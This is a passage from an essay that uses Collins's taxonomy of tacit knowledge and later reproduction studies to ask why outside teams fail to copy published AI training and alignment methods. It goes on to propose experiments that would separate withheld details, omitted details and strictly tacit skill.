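It is also hard to tell what a successful visit has passed on, because visitors may pick up a skill but may also hear a secret that their hosts would never have printed. In the sapphire case, Checkhov brought silk thread and a better crystal as well as his experience, and the Glasgow group kept trying because they trusted him. Success after a visit is therefore weak evidence of strictly tacit knowledge. The banister rail and Harrison's second laser are stronger evidence that secrecy was not the whole problem, although they point more to unrecognised knowledge than to knowledge that cannot be expressed.

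A visit is not always necessary either, because a capable team can sometimes work out for itself a technique it cannot learn from others. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian results using tungsten wire. Collins also noted that the British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the TEA laser.

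The classification depends heavily on Collins's judgement. He assigned the vacuum and the short thread to "categories 1 and/or 2" and found aspects of three categories in the greasing. No second observer sorted the same details independently, so it is unknown how often two people would agree. The word "tacit" came late to the laser study. Collins told Fetz that he had never heard of tacit knowledge until a referee suggested that he was describing it. Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should specify for whom and when. For example, the Glasgow group did not know the right amount of grease in 1997 but could judge it from experience two years later.

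Everyone could agree on whether a TEA laser worked, because a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke. Physicists had no such test for the gravitational wave detectors of the early 1970s, which Collins studied later. They disagreed about whether a good detector should detect anything, so they could not agree on who had repeated the experiment properly. Collins calls this problem the experimenter's regress. Alignment methods fall between these two cases. An outside team can measure how often its model refuses harmless requests and compare the figure with the original model's, but two teams with the same figure may still disagree about whether their models behave well.

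## Whether a secret counts as tacit knowledge

Collins originally counted concealed knowledge as one of five kinds of tacit knowledge. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) reduced the five to three and grouped secrets with several other things that people could say but don't. Collins sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit, and ranks the three kinds by how hard it is to make each explicit.

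| Kind | Resistance | What keeps it unsaid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Weak | How people stand to each other, or the cost of spelling it out | A trick that a scientist hides from a visiting rival |
| Somatic | Medium | The nature of the human body and brain | Balancing on a bicycle |
| Collective | Strong | It belongs to the practices of a society, and people learn it by taking part | How close to walk to a stranger in the street |

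Cycling shows the difference between somatic and collective knowledge. Balancing is somatic, and Polanyi's formula describes how riders do it, though they can't explain it themselves. Riding in traffic also requires collective knowledge, a sense of what other road users expect, which varies from place to place.

Collins lists four ways to make knowledge explicit: saying more, translating it into a form the other person can read, building a machine that does the task, and explaining it scientifically. Telling a secret usually requires only saying more, which isn't enough to teach a beginner to ride a bicycle.

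In 2010 Collins knew of no way to describe collective knowledge or to build a machine that could mimic it. Machines have since learned to drive in city traffic and hold fluent conversations, so this part of the ranking looks weaker now. But they learned without anyone writing out all the social rules, most of which remain unwritten.

The relational kind also includes knowledge that people must see to understand, knowledge that would take too much work to write down, mismatched salience and unrecognised knowledge. Collins calls it a "ragbag category" but a vital one. He now thinks much of what the TEA laser builders learned from each other was relational, so they could in principle have put it into words.

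### The argument from contact

Collins explains his reasoning most clearly in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of the book. He describes relational knowledge as "tacit for no deep reason". Someone might be keeping a secret, or might not realise what the other person needs to hear. But he argues that until someone spells this knowledge out, it "looks and feels just like the other kinds" to the person who lacks it, who has to get it by dealing with someone who has it.

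The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What makes knowledge tacit is how it travels. If people get it through contact with someone who has it, it is tacit.
2. Secrets and skills both travel through contact.
3. Secrets and skills are therefore both tacit.

Many of the secrets Collins studied did pass through personal contact. One laser scientist complained that a rival laboratory showed him roughly what its equipment looked like but revealed nothing about a technique involving the mirrors. A cunning visitor might have worked it out by watching closely. Collins also quotes John Singleton's account of Japanese pottery workshops, where people describe learning the craft as stealing the master's secrets. An apprentice who asks a question may be told that he should have been watching. He picks up the master's tricks and skill in the same way, so he has little reason to distinguish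 them.

However, people can also pass on a secret without meeting. Someone could email a laboratory's filtering threshold to a stranger, who could use it the same afternoon. A leaked file would not give the stranger a skill in this way. For example, reading the Moscow notebooks would probably not have taught a newcomer how much grease to use.

Collins partly anticipates this objection. He distinguishes the laser scientists' secrets from a coded message that gives the meeting place of a U-boat, because nobody had written the scientists' secrets down. This makes them less explicit than the message, which is one of his reasons for calling them tacit. But that reason doesn't apply to much of what AI laboratories withhold. A threshold is usually already in a configuration file, and a grader's instructions are text. These secrets are more like the coded message than the mirror technique, since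 the laboratory could share them by letting someone read what is already written.

People don't always learn skills through contact with others either. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber (2013) reviews the book from the standpoint of science teaching and argues that people learn to cycle mainly from the feedback of their own bodies, while advice from other riders helps them avoid some bruises. Collins accepts that a person could rediscover how to balance without a teacher.

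The first premise, that what matters is how knowledge travels, makes sense from the learner's point of view. A physicist who wants a working laser should visit someone who has one, whether the missing detail is a secret or a skill. But the two still differ, because someone ordered to disclose what they know could hand over the secret but not the skill. The premise also fits awkwardly with the rest of the book, where Collins classifies knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit, which for a secret is somebody's decision to withhold it.

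Collins has two further reasons for calling secrets tacit. First, there is no sharp line between secrets and other kinds of relational knowledge. A scientist who answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing is hard to tell apart from one who doesn't know what the visitor needs. This is true, but some cases are clear, such as a company lawyer refusing to release a dataset. Second, people could tell any one piece of relational knowledge but could never tell all of it at once. Collins thinks an end to secrecy is no more likely than an end to crime. He is probably right, but an outsider who needs one threshold needs only that secret to be told.

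Collins concludes that because such secrets are not explicit knowledge, "we might as well call them 'tacit'". But many people take "tacit" to mean that nobody could put the knowledge into words. A company could truthfully say, in Collins's sense, that its method depends on tacit knowledge, and leave its listeners believing that disclosure is impossible. Lynch (2013) notes in *At the margins of tacit knowledge* that people have exploited this kind of ambiguity in labour disputes.

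### What the critics say

Taber calls relational knowledge an "interloper" among the kinds of tacit knowledge. If one person knows something and doesn't tell another, the first has explicit knowledge and the second is simply ignorant, so the knowledge isn't tacit for either of them. This is a strong objection to calling secrets tacit, but it doesn't apply to everything in Collins's category of relational knowledge. The laser builders who kept a lead short didn't know that its length mattered, so they had no explicit knowledge of it to share.

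The two reviews that Collins answered appeared in the journal of the Polanyi Society. One reviewer, the philosopher Charles Lowney, asked whether knowledge that people can make explicit should be called tacit. Collins replied that the same knowledge can be tacit at one moment and explicit at another. While it is tacit, people can pass it on only in the ways that tacit knowledge allows. This is a reasonable answer to Lowney, because knowledge that someone could make explicit can still be tacit until they do.

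It doesn't answer Taber, though, because a secret can be explicit to some people and unknown to others at the same time. Engineers may discuss a threshold every day while nobody outside the company has heard of it. Soler and Zwart's advice to say for whom knowledge is tacit, and not only when, deals with this better.

Thornton makes a different objection in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, which is that Collins classifies tasks rather than what a person knows about how to do them. For example, a skilled typist finds the keys without thinking, a beginner searches for them, and a machine types without knowing anything. Thornton would expect a theory of tacit knowledge to focus on the difference between the typist and the beginner. But Collins says that the limits on how humans type efficiently have "nothing to do with knowledge as knowledge", partly because a machine could do the same job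 without those limits.

Thornton thinks this leads to an odd result, which he calls "action at a distance". If an engineer somewhere builds a robot that can ride a bicycle, every cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit, even though no cyclist can explain more than before.

Thornton is right about the cyclist, and Collins was somewhat uneasy on this point before Thornton's paper appeared. In his reply to the reviewers, Collins wanted to analyse knowledge as "stuff" that people pass around, but also held that only humans know things. He conceded that there was "something not quite squared-away there".

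But anyone trying to copy an alignment method has good reason to care about whether they can do the task. In the invented example, a researcher thought that some refusals "looked wrong". If her laboratory trained a model on her verdicts and the model caught the same bad refusals, she would be no better at explaining what she saw, but an outside team with a copy of the model would no longer need her explanation. This focus on the task is closer to Collins's approach than to Thornton's.

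Soler and Zwart keep the relational kind but want to redefine and rename it. They stress how different it is from somatic and collective knowledge, and argue that Collins's definition misses the principle that separates it from them. Collins gives some support to this view in his preface, where he notes that somatic and collective knowledge do not become explicit when social arrangements change. If a laboratory changes its policy, outsiders can read its threshold that day, but the change will not teach them a somatic skill such as riding a bicycle.

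One sub-type of relational knowledge that Soler and Zwart also consider raises the possibility of tacit knowledge that is individual and intellectual, which seems to have no place in Collins's scheme. The researcher's ability to spot bad refusals might be an example, since it is hardly a bodily skill like balancing and her colleagues don't share it. Collins could reply that the somatic kind includes the brain as well as the rest of the body.

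### Three narrower terms

Even a better definition of relational knowledge would put a lawyer's refusal in the same category as a random seed that nobody thought to report. For alignment methods, it is more useful to call the knowledge withheld in the first case and omitted in the second, and to keep "tacit" for what is strictly tacit. These terms distinguish knowledge by what an outsider needs to obtain it: permission for withheld knowledge, somebody's time for omitted knowledge, and usually practice or working contact for strictly tacit knowledge. Unrecognised knowledge and mismatched salience still need their own names, because in both cases a willing holder could state the missing detail but doesn't yet know it needs stating.

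The narrower terms are less useful than Collins's broad one to an outside team that cannot yet tell why its copy failed, and they can suggest that each method belongs under a single label. Collins warns against a similar mistake with his own terms. When Lowney offered the skill of a master craftsman as an example of relational knowledge, Collins objected that all three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in the same activity. For example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but deciding whether a loaf is good enough to sell depends on what people in that society accept. Similarly, a particular threshold in RLHF can be withheld and a particular judgement may be strictly tacit, but neither label fits RLHF as a whole.

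The advantage of the narrower terms is that they make it harder for a company to excuse a refusal to answer a question by calling a secret tacit. They also distinguish such a refusal from an engineer's inability to answer.

### A setting adjusted by feel

Suppose an engineer adjusts the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during RLHF. She raises it whenever the answers start to look repetitive, and keeps no notes. When a colleague asks how she decides, she thinks about it and says she raises the penalty by about a tenth when a third of the sampled answers begin with the same phrase.

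Collins would call her rule relational tacit knowledge until she stated it, and explicit knowledge afterwards. In the narrower terms, it was omitted knowledge all along if she and her employer would have shared it with anyone who asked. Making the adjustment by feel doesn't mean she can't explain it. A touch typist who can't remember where a letter is on the keyboard can find out by typing it and looking down. If the company forbids her to tell outsiders, the rule is withheld, even if she has never put it into words.

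People can often say more than they realise when something prompts them. Stephen Henry, the doctor who wrote the other review for the Polanyi Society, had filmed doctors and patients during routine appointments and interviewed them using the recordings. Most of their comments were about things they had not noticed at the time. The engineer could go through her training logs in the same way.

Her answer might still not be enough, because an outsider who follows her rule might misunderstand what she counts as the same phrase. Bob Harrison had a similar problem when he built his first TEA laser. He already knew that the leads had to be short, but he made them too long. Scientists only later settled on a limit of 8 inches (20 cm).

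If the researcher can clear up an outsider's confusion with a definition or some examples, she could also have written down the missing part. The outsider's model may also need different numbers. But if she answers every question and shares her logs, and competent outsiders with a similar model still change the penalty at the wrong moments, part of her skill is probably strictly tacit.

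## Details left out because writing them down takes effort

A detail may be missing because nobody had a reason to spend an afternoon writing it down. People will attribute the omission to secrecy if they distrust the laboratory, or to tacit knowledge if they admire its engineers.

Economists have a natural interest in omissions, because writing things down takes time and money. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, accepted that tacit knowledge exists, but thought economists were using the term for anything that nobody had written down. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, cites a review that found the same ambiguity in writing on management. Some authors called knowledge tacit if it was hard to express, and others if nobody had expressed it yet.

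### Sorting knowledge by its codebook

Cowan and colleagues built their classification around a codebook, a kind of dictionary that people need to write knowledge down and to understand what others have written. For machine learning researchers, it would include what "learning rate" means and how to read a configuration file. Readers who lack the codebook may therefore find a document meaningless even if it is clear to others.

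The classification is a tree, which Kimble describes in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*. It amounts to four questions:

1. Has someone already put the knowledge into a form that the group uses? If so, it is codified, and a codebook exists.
2. If not, could anyone put it into words? If nobody could, it is inarticulable.
3. If somebody could, is there a codebook that the group has stopped consulting? Cowan and colleagues call this a displaced codebook.
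4. If there is no codebook, do people disagree about what to do? If they agree, they can carry on without written rules. If they disagree, someone in authority may settle the dispute and write a codebook. Without such an authority, the group may end up following a guru.

Cowan and colleagues called knowledge that cannot be put into words "not very interesting" and set it aside. Bartholomaei explains that economists have little to say about it because nobody has to decide whether to codify it. Collins had called concealed knowledge, including omitted details, uninteresting, so the economists were interested in the kind of detail he passed over.

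"The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness" uses the term "displaced codebook" for manuals that a group of researchers all learned from and no longer mention. They look something up only when they disagree or forget. A visitor who hears their jargon and sees them agree without explanation may conclude that they share a great deal of tacit knowledge, even though the knowledge is in the manuals. For example, a team might report that it used "standard settings", meaning the defaults of a popular software library. An outsider who knew which library could look them up in a minute.

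According to Kimble, Cowan and colleagues believed that many studies of tacit knowledge had made this visitor's mistake. The criticism partly fits Collins's sapphire study, since the Russians had mentioned both the pork fat and the short thread in a book. It fits the TEA laser less well, because scientists settled on a maximum length for the lead only after people had built working lasers.

The classification tree has no separate branch for knowledge that people don't realise they have. A laser builder who doesn't know that the lead's length matters, for example, can't decide whether it is worth writing down. Even a laboratory willing to share its methods can find this kind of knowledge the hardest to disclose.

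### What writing things down costs

Cowan and colleagues held that people decide whether to codify something by weighing the costs and benefits as they see them. Adding a detail to an existing codebook takes little work, but if there is no codebook, someone must first develop the concepts and vocabulary, which is especially hard when people disagree. Kimble adds that somebody has to keep the codebook consistent as new terms come in, and that this is hardest in a new field whose terms haven't settled.

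Some omitted details can therefore take much more effort to write down than others. In the invented example about refusals, the team could have mentioned its five random seeds in one sentence. Explaining why some refusals "looked wrong" might have taken weeks of sorting examples and arguing about labels. Even if the researcher could have done it eventually, her colleagues might reasonably have preferred to train the next model.

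A company may also avoid writing something down because written knowledge is easier to copy. In that case the company is withholding the detail rather than omitting it to save effort, but the detail goes unrecorded either way.

### The abilities behind a written rule

Critics of this approach point out that a codebook can't contain everything a reader needs to understand it. Kimble reports an argument by Paul Duguid, a scholar of organisations, that a reader who needs a codebook to understand a message may need another to understand the codebook. The explanations are then either circular or endless. In practice people reach a point where they need no further explanation, because they can already do things that nobody has spelled out for them. Polanyi had similarly argued that formulas and maps are meaningless without a person's tacit ability to use them.

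*If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge* (Nightingale, 2003) develops the objection using the work of John Searle, a philosopher who argued that people can follow rules only by relying on background abilities that are not themselves rules. Nightingale rejects the simple division between tacit and codified knowledge, and with it the theory that information technology can codify tacit knowledge. He traces the mistake to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI who explained thinking as an abstract program. His own account connects what people say to their mental states and brain processes.

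Nightingale's objection works against anyone who thinks a document can contain everything its reader needs, but it doesn't make every missing detail tacit. To follow the instruction "discard requests with a confidence below 0.87", a reader must already know how to program and what the confidence score means. A competent outsider knows both and lacks only the number. Unwritten abilities matter more when the writer and reader have different training.

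Omitted details also matter when an organisation mistakes its documents for all of its knowledge. Kimble gives the example of Xerox, whose early efforts to manage knowledge recorded how the company thought people should work but ignored the knowledge employees had gained by doing the work, which later proved vital.

### How much machine learning papers leave out

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detail is missing from 23 machine learning papers, nearly all from a leading conference in 2024. It used PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce research. For each paper, experts had listed what a faithful reproduction requires, for a total of 8,921 requirements. One specifies a learning rate of 0.000005, a batch size of 64 and 6,000 training steps.

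A language model compared each requirement with the paper and had to cite the passage on which it based its verdict. It judged that the papers fully specified 45.4 per cent of the requirements, partly specified 50.2 per cent and did not mention 4.4 per cent. The papers fully specified 37.3 per cent of the requirements for writing the code, 50.5 per cent of those for running the experiments and 60.6 per cent of those for analysing the results. For obtaining the data, the figure was only 5.4 per cent.

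The model also labelled the gaps in each incomplete description. Many descriptions had more than one gap, so the percentages below are shares of all gaps, not of requirements.

| Type of gap | Share of gaps (%) |
|---|---|
| Missing setting, such as a learning rate | 26.2 |
| Vague description | 21.9 |
| Only a reference to another source | 13.4 |
| Missing detail of the code | 10.9 |
| Missing detail of a method used for comparison | 10.8 |
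| Missing web address | 5.5 |
| Information only in a figure | 5.1 |
| Ambiguous specification | 4.1 |
| Implicit assumption | 1.5 |

Authors could have written down almost everything in the table. Liu and colleagues say the gaps exist because authors write enough to convince a reviewer, which is less than someone needs to run the experiment. This fits the economists' account, in which the author does the work of adding detail and strangers get most of the benefit.

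The figures have some weaknesses. The language model gave only 64 per cent of its labels with high confidence. It checked only the papers, although 15 of the 23 had public code that might contain settings the papers left out. One paper accounts for about 1,273 of the requirements because it tested many combinations of settings, but this hardly distorts the total, since the median paper fully specified 45.3 per cent of its requirements.

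### What fuller records change

Liu and colleagues then tested whether fuller records would help. They combined each paper with the experts' requirements and any available code in files that an AI agent could search. On 115 questions about details such as settings and data preparation, agents scored 92.6 per cent with these records and 67.8 per cent with only the paper and any public code.

The gain was smaller when agents had to reproduce the experiments. Across 150 tasks from 15 papers, the fuller records raised the score, which gives harder tasks more weight, from 57.4 to 64.4 per cent. The score rose by 4.9 points on easy tasks and 8.5 on hard ones.

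Even this may overstate the benefit, because Liu and colleagues compiled the records partly from the same requirements that they used to grade the attempts. The agents with fuller records had, in effect, seen some of the marking scheme. They still lost more than a third of the marks, though tacit knowledge may not explain the loss, since the agents had limited budgets and could make mistakes. On one paper, an agent working from the original code struggled so much with the software that it completed only three training attempts. The agent with the fuller record rewrote the code for a different software library and trained 17 models.

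Papers also leave out most of what failed. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues gave agents five open-ended research tasks, with or without a record of earlier agents' failed and partly successful attempts. On one task, an agent without the record tried an approach that didn't work after 19 minutes, abandoned it, and tried it again more than five hours later. The agents with the record made useful progress sooner on all five tasks, but finished ahead on only three. On another task, the agent with the record kept to a recommended design, while the agent without it found a better one that the record didn't mention. So Collins was probably right that scientists should report their failures, although a reader can follow such a report too closely.

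Keeping this kind of record used to take a lot of work. Liu and colleagues built a tool that goes through a researcher's conversations with a coding agent after each session and records the decisions, results and dead ends. It works only if the agent is involved throughout the project, but many AI researchers now work this way. As recording takes less work, lack of time becomes a weaker explanation for missing details.

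### Defining tacit knowledge by what an agent can recover

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines tacit knowledge as whatever an AI agent cannot work out from a paper alone but can work out with more resources. It describes four levels of resources, each including everything in the previous one, and matches the additions to Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge.

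| Level | What the agent has | Kind of knowledge it can now recover |
|---|---|---|
| $R_0$ | The paper | None that counts as tacit |
| $R_1$ | Also the papers it cites, with their code | Relational |
| $R_2$ | Also the errors, logs and scores from running its own attempt | Somatic |
| $R_3$ | Also papers from the wider field that share its practices, with their code and the results of running it | Collective |

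Let $\Phi$ be all the decisions that someone must get right to reproduce the paper, and let $R \vdash_A \phi$ mean that agent $A$ can correctly work out decision $\phi$ from resources $R$. The paper's tacit knowledge is then

$$K = \{\phi \in \Phi \mid R_0 \nvdash_A \phi \ \text{and}\ R_3 \vdash_A \phi\}$$

$K$ contains every decision that the agent can't make from the paper but can make with all four levels of resources. A decision counts as somatic if the agent fails to make it at $R_1$ but succeeds at $R_2$. For example, the agent might discover from the training logs that it set up a calculation wrongly.

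Li and colleagues built a system that uses all these resources and tested it on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning (learning from networks of connected items). They measured the gap between the scores of the system's code and the official code, as a percentage of the higher score. Code that wouldn't run counted as a gap of 100 per cent. The average gap was 10.04 per cent, compared with about 35 per cent for the best earlier system.

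They also ran ablations, removing one part of the system at a time. The table gives the resulting gaps in two of the three fields.

| Version of the system | Recommendation (%) | Time series (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.77 | 9.94 |
| Without analysing how the paper reuses code from papers it cites | 21.77 | 25.44 |
| Without practices from the wider field | 36.88 | 38.66 |
| Without selecting the most relevant cited papers | 44.33 | 47.66 |
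| Without running and correcting the code | 49.55 | 52.33 |

Running and correcting the code mattered most, but the ablations don't show how much of the missing knowledge is of each kind. For recommendation systems, the four increases add up to about 109 points, more than the largest possible gap, so the parts must depend on each other. Some of the increase when correction was removed may also come from ordinary bugs that stopped the code from running.

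### Whether these studies measure tacit knowledge

The studies mostly measure knowledge that could have been written down but was left out, though both use the word "tacit". A missing learning rate, for example, is a number its author could have typed. Liu and colleagues could count only what experts had managed to write as requirements, so they could not find knowledge that nobody can express. Their figure of 1.5 per cent for implicit assumptions doesn't measure such knowledge either, because an expert had put those requirements into words too.

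The definition by Li and colleagues excludes strictly tacit knowledge even more directly. If an agent can't recover something with all four levels of resources, it isn't in $K$, however essential it is. But a setting that a company deliberately hid would count as somatic tacit knowledge if an agent found it by trial and error. The definition also depends on the agent. If a stronger model could work out more from the paper alone, the same paper would contain less tacit knowledge.

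Matching the official score doesn't prove that the agent recovered the original decisions. The system compares its results with the published ones while it corrects the code, so it could reach that score with different settings.

Some of the results support Cowan and colleagues. In two of the fields, the system took or adapted more than 70 per cent of its initial code from cited papers. Much of what was missing from each paper was therefore available elsewhere, like the contents of a displaced codebook. The system also wrote down common practices it found across the field, such as ways of sampling data, and other models did better when they used these notes. Li and colleagues call this collective tacit knowledge, but it can't be strictly tacit if a program wrote it down and other programs could use it.

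Readers can also miss the importance of a detail that a paper does include. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce a study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The original astronomers had measured the stars' spread as about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or roughly 9,000 light years. The agents tried 12 reasonable combinations of choices that the method left open and got answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. The only combination that matched the original result included a small correction to a satellite's distance measurements. The astronomers had included this correction in their paper, but the agents hadn't realised that it mattered for this calculation.

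This is mismatched salience, the same problem the Glasgow group had with the drawing of the short thread. A check for missing numbers would not have found it. Wang and colleagues' own draft has a clear omission, with placeholders where the names and settings of their AI models should be.

All these studies concern published research, and most of the machine learning papers came with public code. Nobody asked the authors why they left details out, and a few may have been protecting an idea for their next paper. But people who release their code are unlikely to be keeping details such as the learning rate secret. If authors like these fully specify fewer than half of the requirements, a gap in a company's report is not by itself evidence of secrecy.

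We can't assume the percentages hold for the companies, though. An academic who leaves out a setting will often send it to anyone who emails. OpenAI said it had decided not to disclose how it trained GPT-4, so lack of time doesn't explain the omission.

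## How to tell a withheld detail from one that cannot be written

To find out why outsiders cannot copy a published method, experimenters could give outside teams increasing amounts of help and see when their copies start to work. The laboratory that developed the method would have to cooperate fully, at least in private.

### Four levels of help

The experimenters would recruit competent teams that had never used the method and assign them at random to four conditions. Each condition would include everything in the previous one, and $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the shares of teams that succeed in each condition.

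1. The team has only the published paper ($s_1$).
2. The holder of the method also answers the team's questions willingly ($s_2$).
3. The team also has the holder's complete files ($s_3$).
4. The team also has working contact with the people who developed the method ($s_4$).

A willing holder suspends its secrecy rules and answers every question as fully as it can, but volunteers nothing. The complete files include data, code, settings, logs and notes on failed runs. Working contact means visiting the developers or working beside them. Li and colleagues also gave AI agents progressively more resources, but never help from the original authors.

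Every team needs the same computers and the same deadline, and the experimenters have to decide in advance what counts as success. Otherwise a difference between conditions might only reflect better equipment or a more generous standard.

The difference $s_2 - s_1$ measures how much teams gain from details that the holder withheld or omitted and that outsiders knew to ask for. Published papers leave out many such details. Wang and colleagues used AI agents and a human expert to check 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, and found that 11 did not fully specify how to get from the public data to the published number. In one case, a study of old stars, the method as stated produced nearly 30,000 stars, but the original analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000. The astronomers may have removed duplicates, applied an extra quality check or used a different version of the data, and an email to them might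 have settled the question.

The experimenters could separate withheld details from omitted ones by adding a group of teams whose questions the laboratory answers under its normal secrecy rules. If these teams do better than teams with only the paper, the gain comes from omitted details. If teams do better still when the laboratory suspends its rules, the further gain comes from withheld details.

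The difference $s_3 - s_2$ measures what nobody knew to ask about, which includes mismatched salience and some unrecognised knowledge. For example, the agents in the star study had no reason to ask about the distance correction they had overlooked, but the astronomers' code would presumably have applied it. Files can preserve a detail even if nobody has noticed that it matters, just as a scale drawing of a TEA laser would record the short lead. But a team may miss the detail among thousands of files and learn it only during a visit.

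The difference $s_4 - s_3$ measures the part that needed contact. Some of this part may not be strictly tacit, because a host may notice a visitor's mistake and give a warning that would have fitted in one sentence. Contact can also give visitors the confidence to keep trying, as it did for the Glasgow physicists. The experimenters could record the visits, add everything the hosts corrected to the files and give them to new teams. If the new teams do as well as the visitors did, someone could have written down the missing part. If several attempts at writing it down make no difference, it is probably strictly tacit.

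Some teams may fail even with contact. Their share, $1 - s_4$, reflects short deadlines, too little computing power, bad luck or an unsound original result. If hardly any team succeeds in any condition, the experimenters will learn nothing about secrecy.

The differences measure gains in success, not amounts of knowledge, and they depend on the order in which teams get help. Suppose a method needs both a secret threshold and skill gained through practice. Teams that learn only the threshold still fail, so $s_2$ is no higher than $s_1$ and the whole gain appears in $s_4 - s_3$. A reader might conclude that the method depends only on skill, although the teams that visited would also have failed without the threshold. The experimenters could check this by giving some teams contact but not the threshold.

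### An example with 20 teams in each condition

This example uses the same invented team, which trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, and all the results below are also invented. The experimenters count a copy as successful if it refuses at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests and at most 5 per cent of harmless ones.

| Condition | Teams that succeed | Success rate (%) | Gain over previous condition (points) | 95% range for the gain |
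|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 3 of 20 | 15 | | |
| Plus willing answers | 9 of 20 | 45 | 30 | 3 to 57 |
| Plus complete files | 13 of 20 | 65 | 20 | −10 to 50 |
| Plus working contact | 17 of 20 | 85 | 20 | −6 to 46 |

Many of the teams that could question the developers asked whether they had filtered the requests, and learned that the confidence threshold was 0.87. Hardly anyone asked how many random seeds the developers had tried, but the training script in the files starts five runs. The teams that worked with the developers also spent two weeks reading refusals beside the researcher who could tell when they "looked wrong".

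The ranges are wide because 20 teams is a small number. With $n$ teams in each condition, the standard error of the difference between success rates $s_a$ and $s_b$ is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_a(1-s_a)}{n} + \frac{s_b(1-s_b)}{n}}$$

and the 95 per cent range extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain. Only the gain from willing answers is clearly above zero. The total gain of 70 points, from the paper alone to working contact, has a range of about 48 to 92, so help certainly matters. But the experimenters could not be confident that contact added anything to the files. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from 65 to 85 per cent, they would need about 73 teams in each condition.

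This would take far too much computing with a large model. If 80 teams each repeated just the first stage of the Amazon recipe once, they would use nearly 13 million processor-hours. The experimenters would have to use a small model or replace the human teams with AI agents, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested fuller records. But it isn't clear what a working visit would mean for an agent.

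Experimenters could also compare the four levels of help by measuring how long teams take to reach a given score, which is a more sensitive measure than success or failure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models this way. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the models and asked them all to speed up the same training script in eight hours of their own working time. Participants with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

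### Evidence from outside the laboratory

A laboratory with valuable secrets is unlikely to volunteer for such an experiment. Outsiders then have to rely on events they didn't arrange, which often fit more than one explanation.

| Event | What to expect if the laboratory withheld a detail | What to expect if the method needs a strictly tacit skill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaks the files | Competent readers soon succeed | Readers still fail |
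| The laboratory releases the details later | Copies succeed soon after the release | Copies fail until people practise or get help |
| Another team rediscovers the method | The team finds the detail by experiment | The team develops the skill by practice |
| A researcher changes employer | The new employer succeeds, and so do people who only read the researcher's notes | People who work with the researcher succeed, but readers of the notes fail |
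| The original team cannot repeat its result | This should not happen, because the team knows its own secrets | This can happen when staff or equipment change |

An event is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. If $W$ means that the laboratory withheld the missing detail, $T$ that the missing part is strictly tacit, and $E$ is the event, then

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid T)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(T)}$$

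Suppose outsiders would succeed after a leak 80 per cent of the time if the detail was a secret, but only 10 per cent of the time if it was a skill. Their success would multiply the odds of secrecy over skill by eight. Suppose also that a rival that hires one of the laboratory's researchers would succeed 80 per cent of the time if the detail was a secret and 70 per cent if it was a skill. The rival's success would multiply the odds by only about 1.14. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats secrecy and skill as alternatives, though both explanations may be partly true.

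A leak is the best of these tests because the readers get files without help. But people rarely leak everything. If someone leaks the settings but not the data, readers may fail because they lack the data, and an observer could wrongly conclude that they lack skill. The files may also be out of date, or the readers may not have the computers to use them. Success is easier to interpret than failure, although the readers may have been about to succeed anyway.

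A later release is usually more complete, and the laboratory may answer questions about it, but the delay is a problem. By the time a laboratory publishes, other researchers may have learned the necessary skills elsewhere, and standard software may do what once took practice. The laboratory may also have turned its engineers' habits into scripts. A team that succeeds with the release in 2026 might have failed with the same files in 2024. It would help to give the release to people trained before the skills became common, though they may be hard to find.

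Rediscovery shows that people can obtain the knowledge without the original holder, but not that the holder could have written it down. People can also work out for themselves how to ride a bicycle, a skill that is hard to put into writing. A stronger test is whether the new team can write instructions that strangers follow successfully.

The new team may also have found a different method. Collins mentions an American group that apparently measured high Qs in glass in a different way from the Russians. That is little evidence of whether the Russians could have explained their own technique. Knowing that something is possible also makes it easier to find. The AI company Prime Intellect asked agents to train a small language model to a fixed standard in fewer steps. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and someone had already claimed a record of 2,600. The agents had to find the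 improvements themselves, but they knew that a better method existed. A rival of an AI laboratory often has the same advantage, because a finished model shows that its developers found some way to train it.

When a researcher moves, the new employer gains their secrets and skills, along with their knowledge of which approaches failed and enough trust in the method to persist with it. The Glasgow physicist who repeated the sapphire measurement at Stanford had been present during Checkhov's visits and could therefore bring both the trick of the short thread and some experience of judging the grease. Success at Stanford can't show which of them mattered. Failure is just as ambiguous if a confidentiality agreement stops the researcher from explaining anything. An observer would learn more from whether a separate team succeeded using only the researcher's notes.

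If the original team cannot repeat its own result, secrecy towards outsiders does not explain the failure. Checkhov failed to reach a high Q on his first visit to Glasgow, although he needed nobody else's secrets. He may have been holding back in front of his hosts, but Collins reports no sign of this. The cause may have been the unfamiliar equipment, the crystals, or something in Moscow practice that nobody had noticed.

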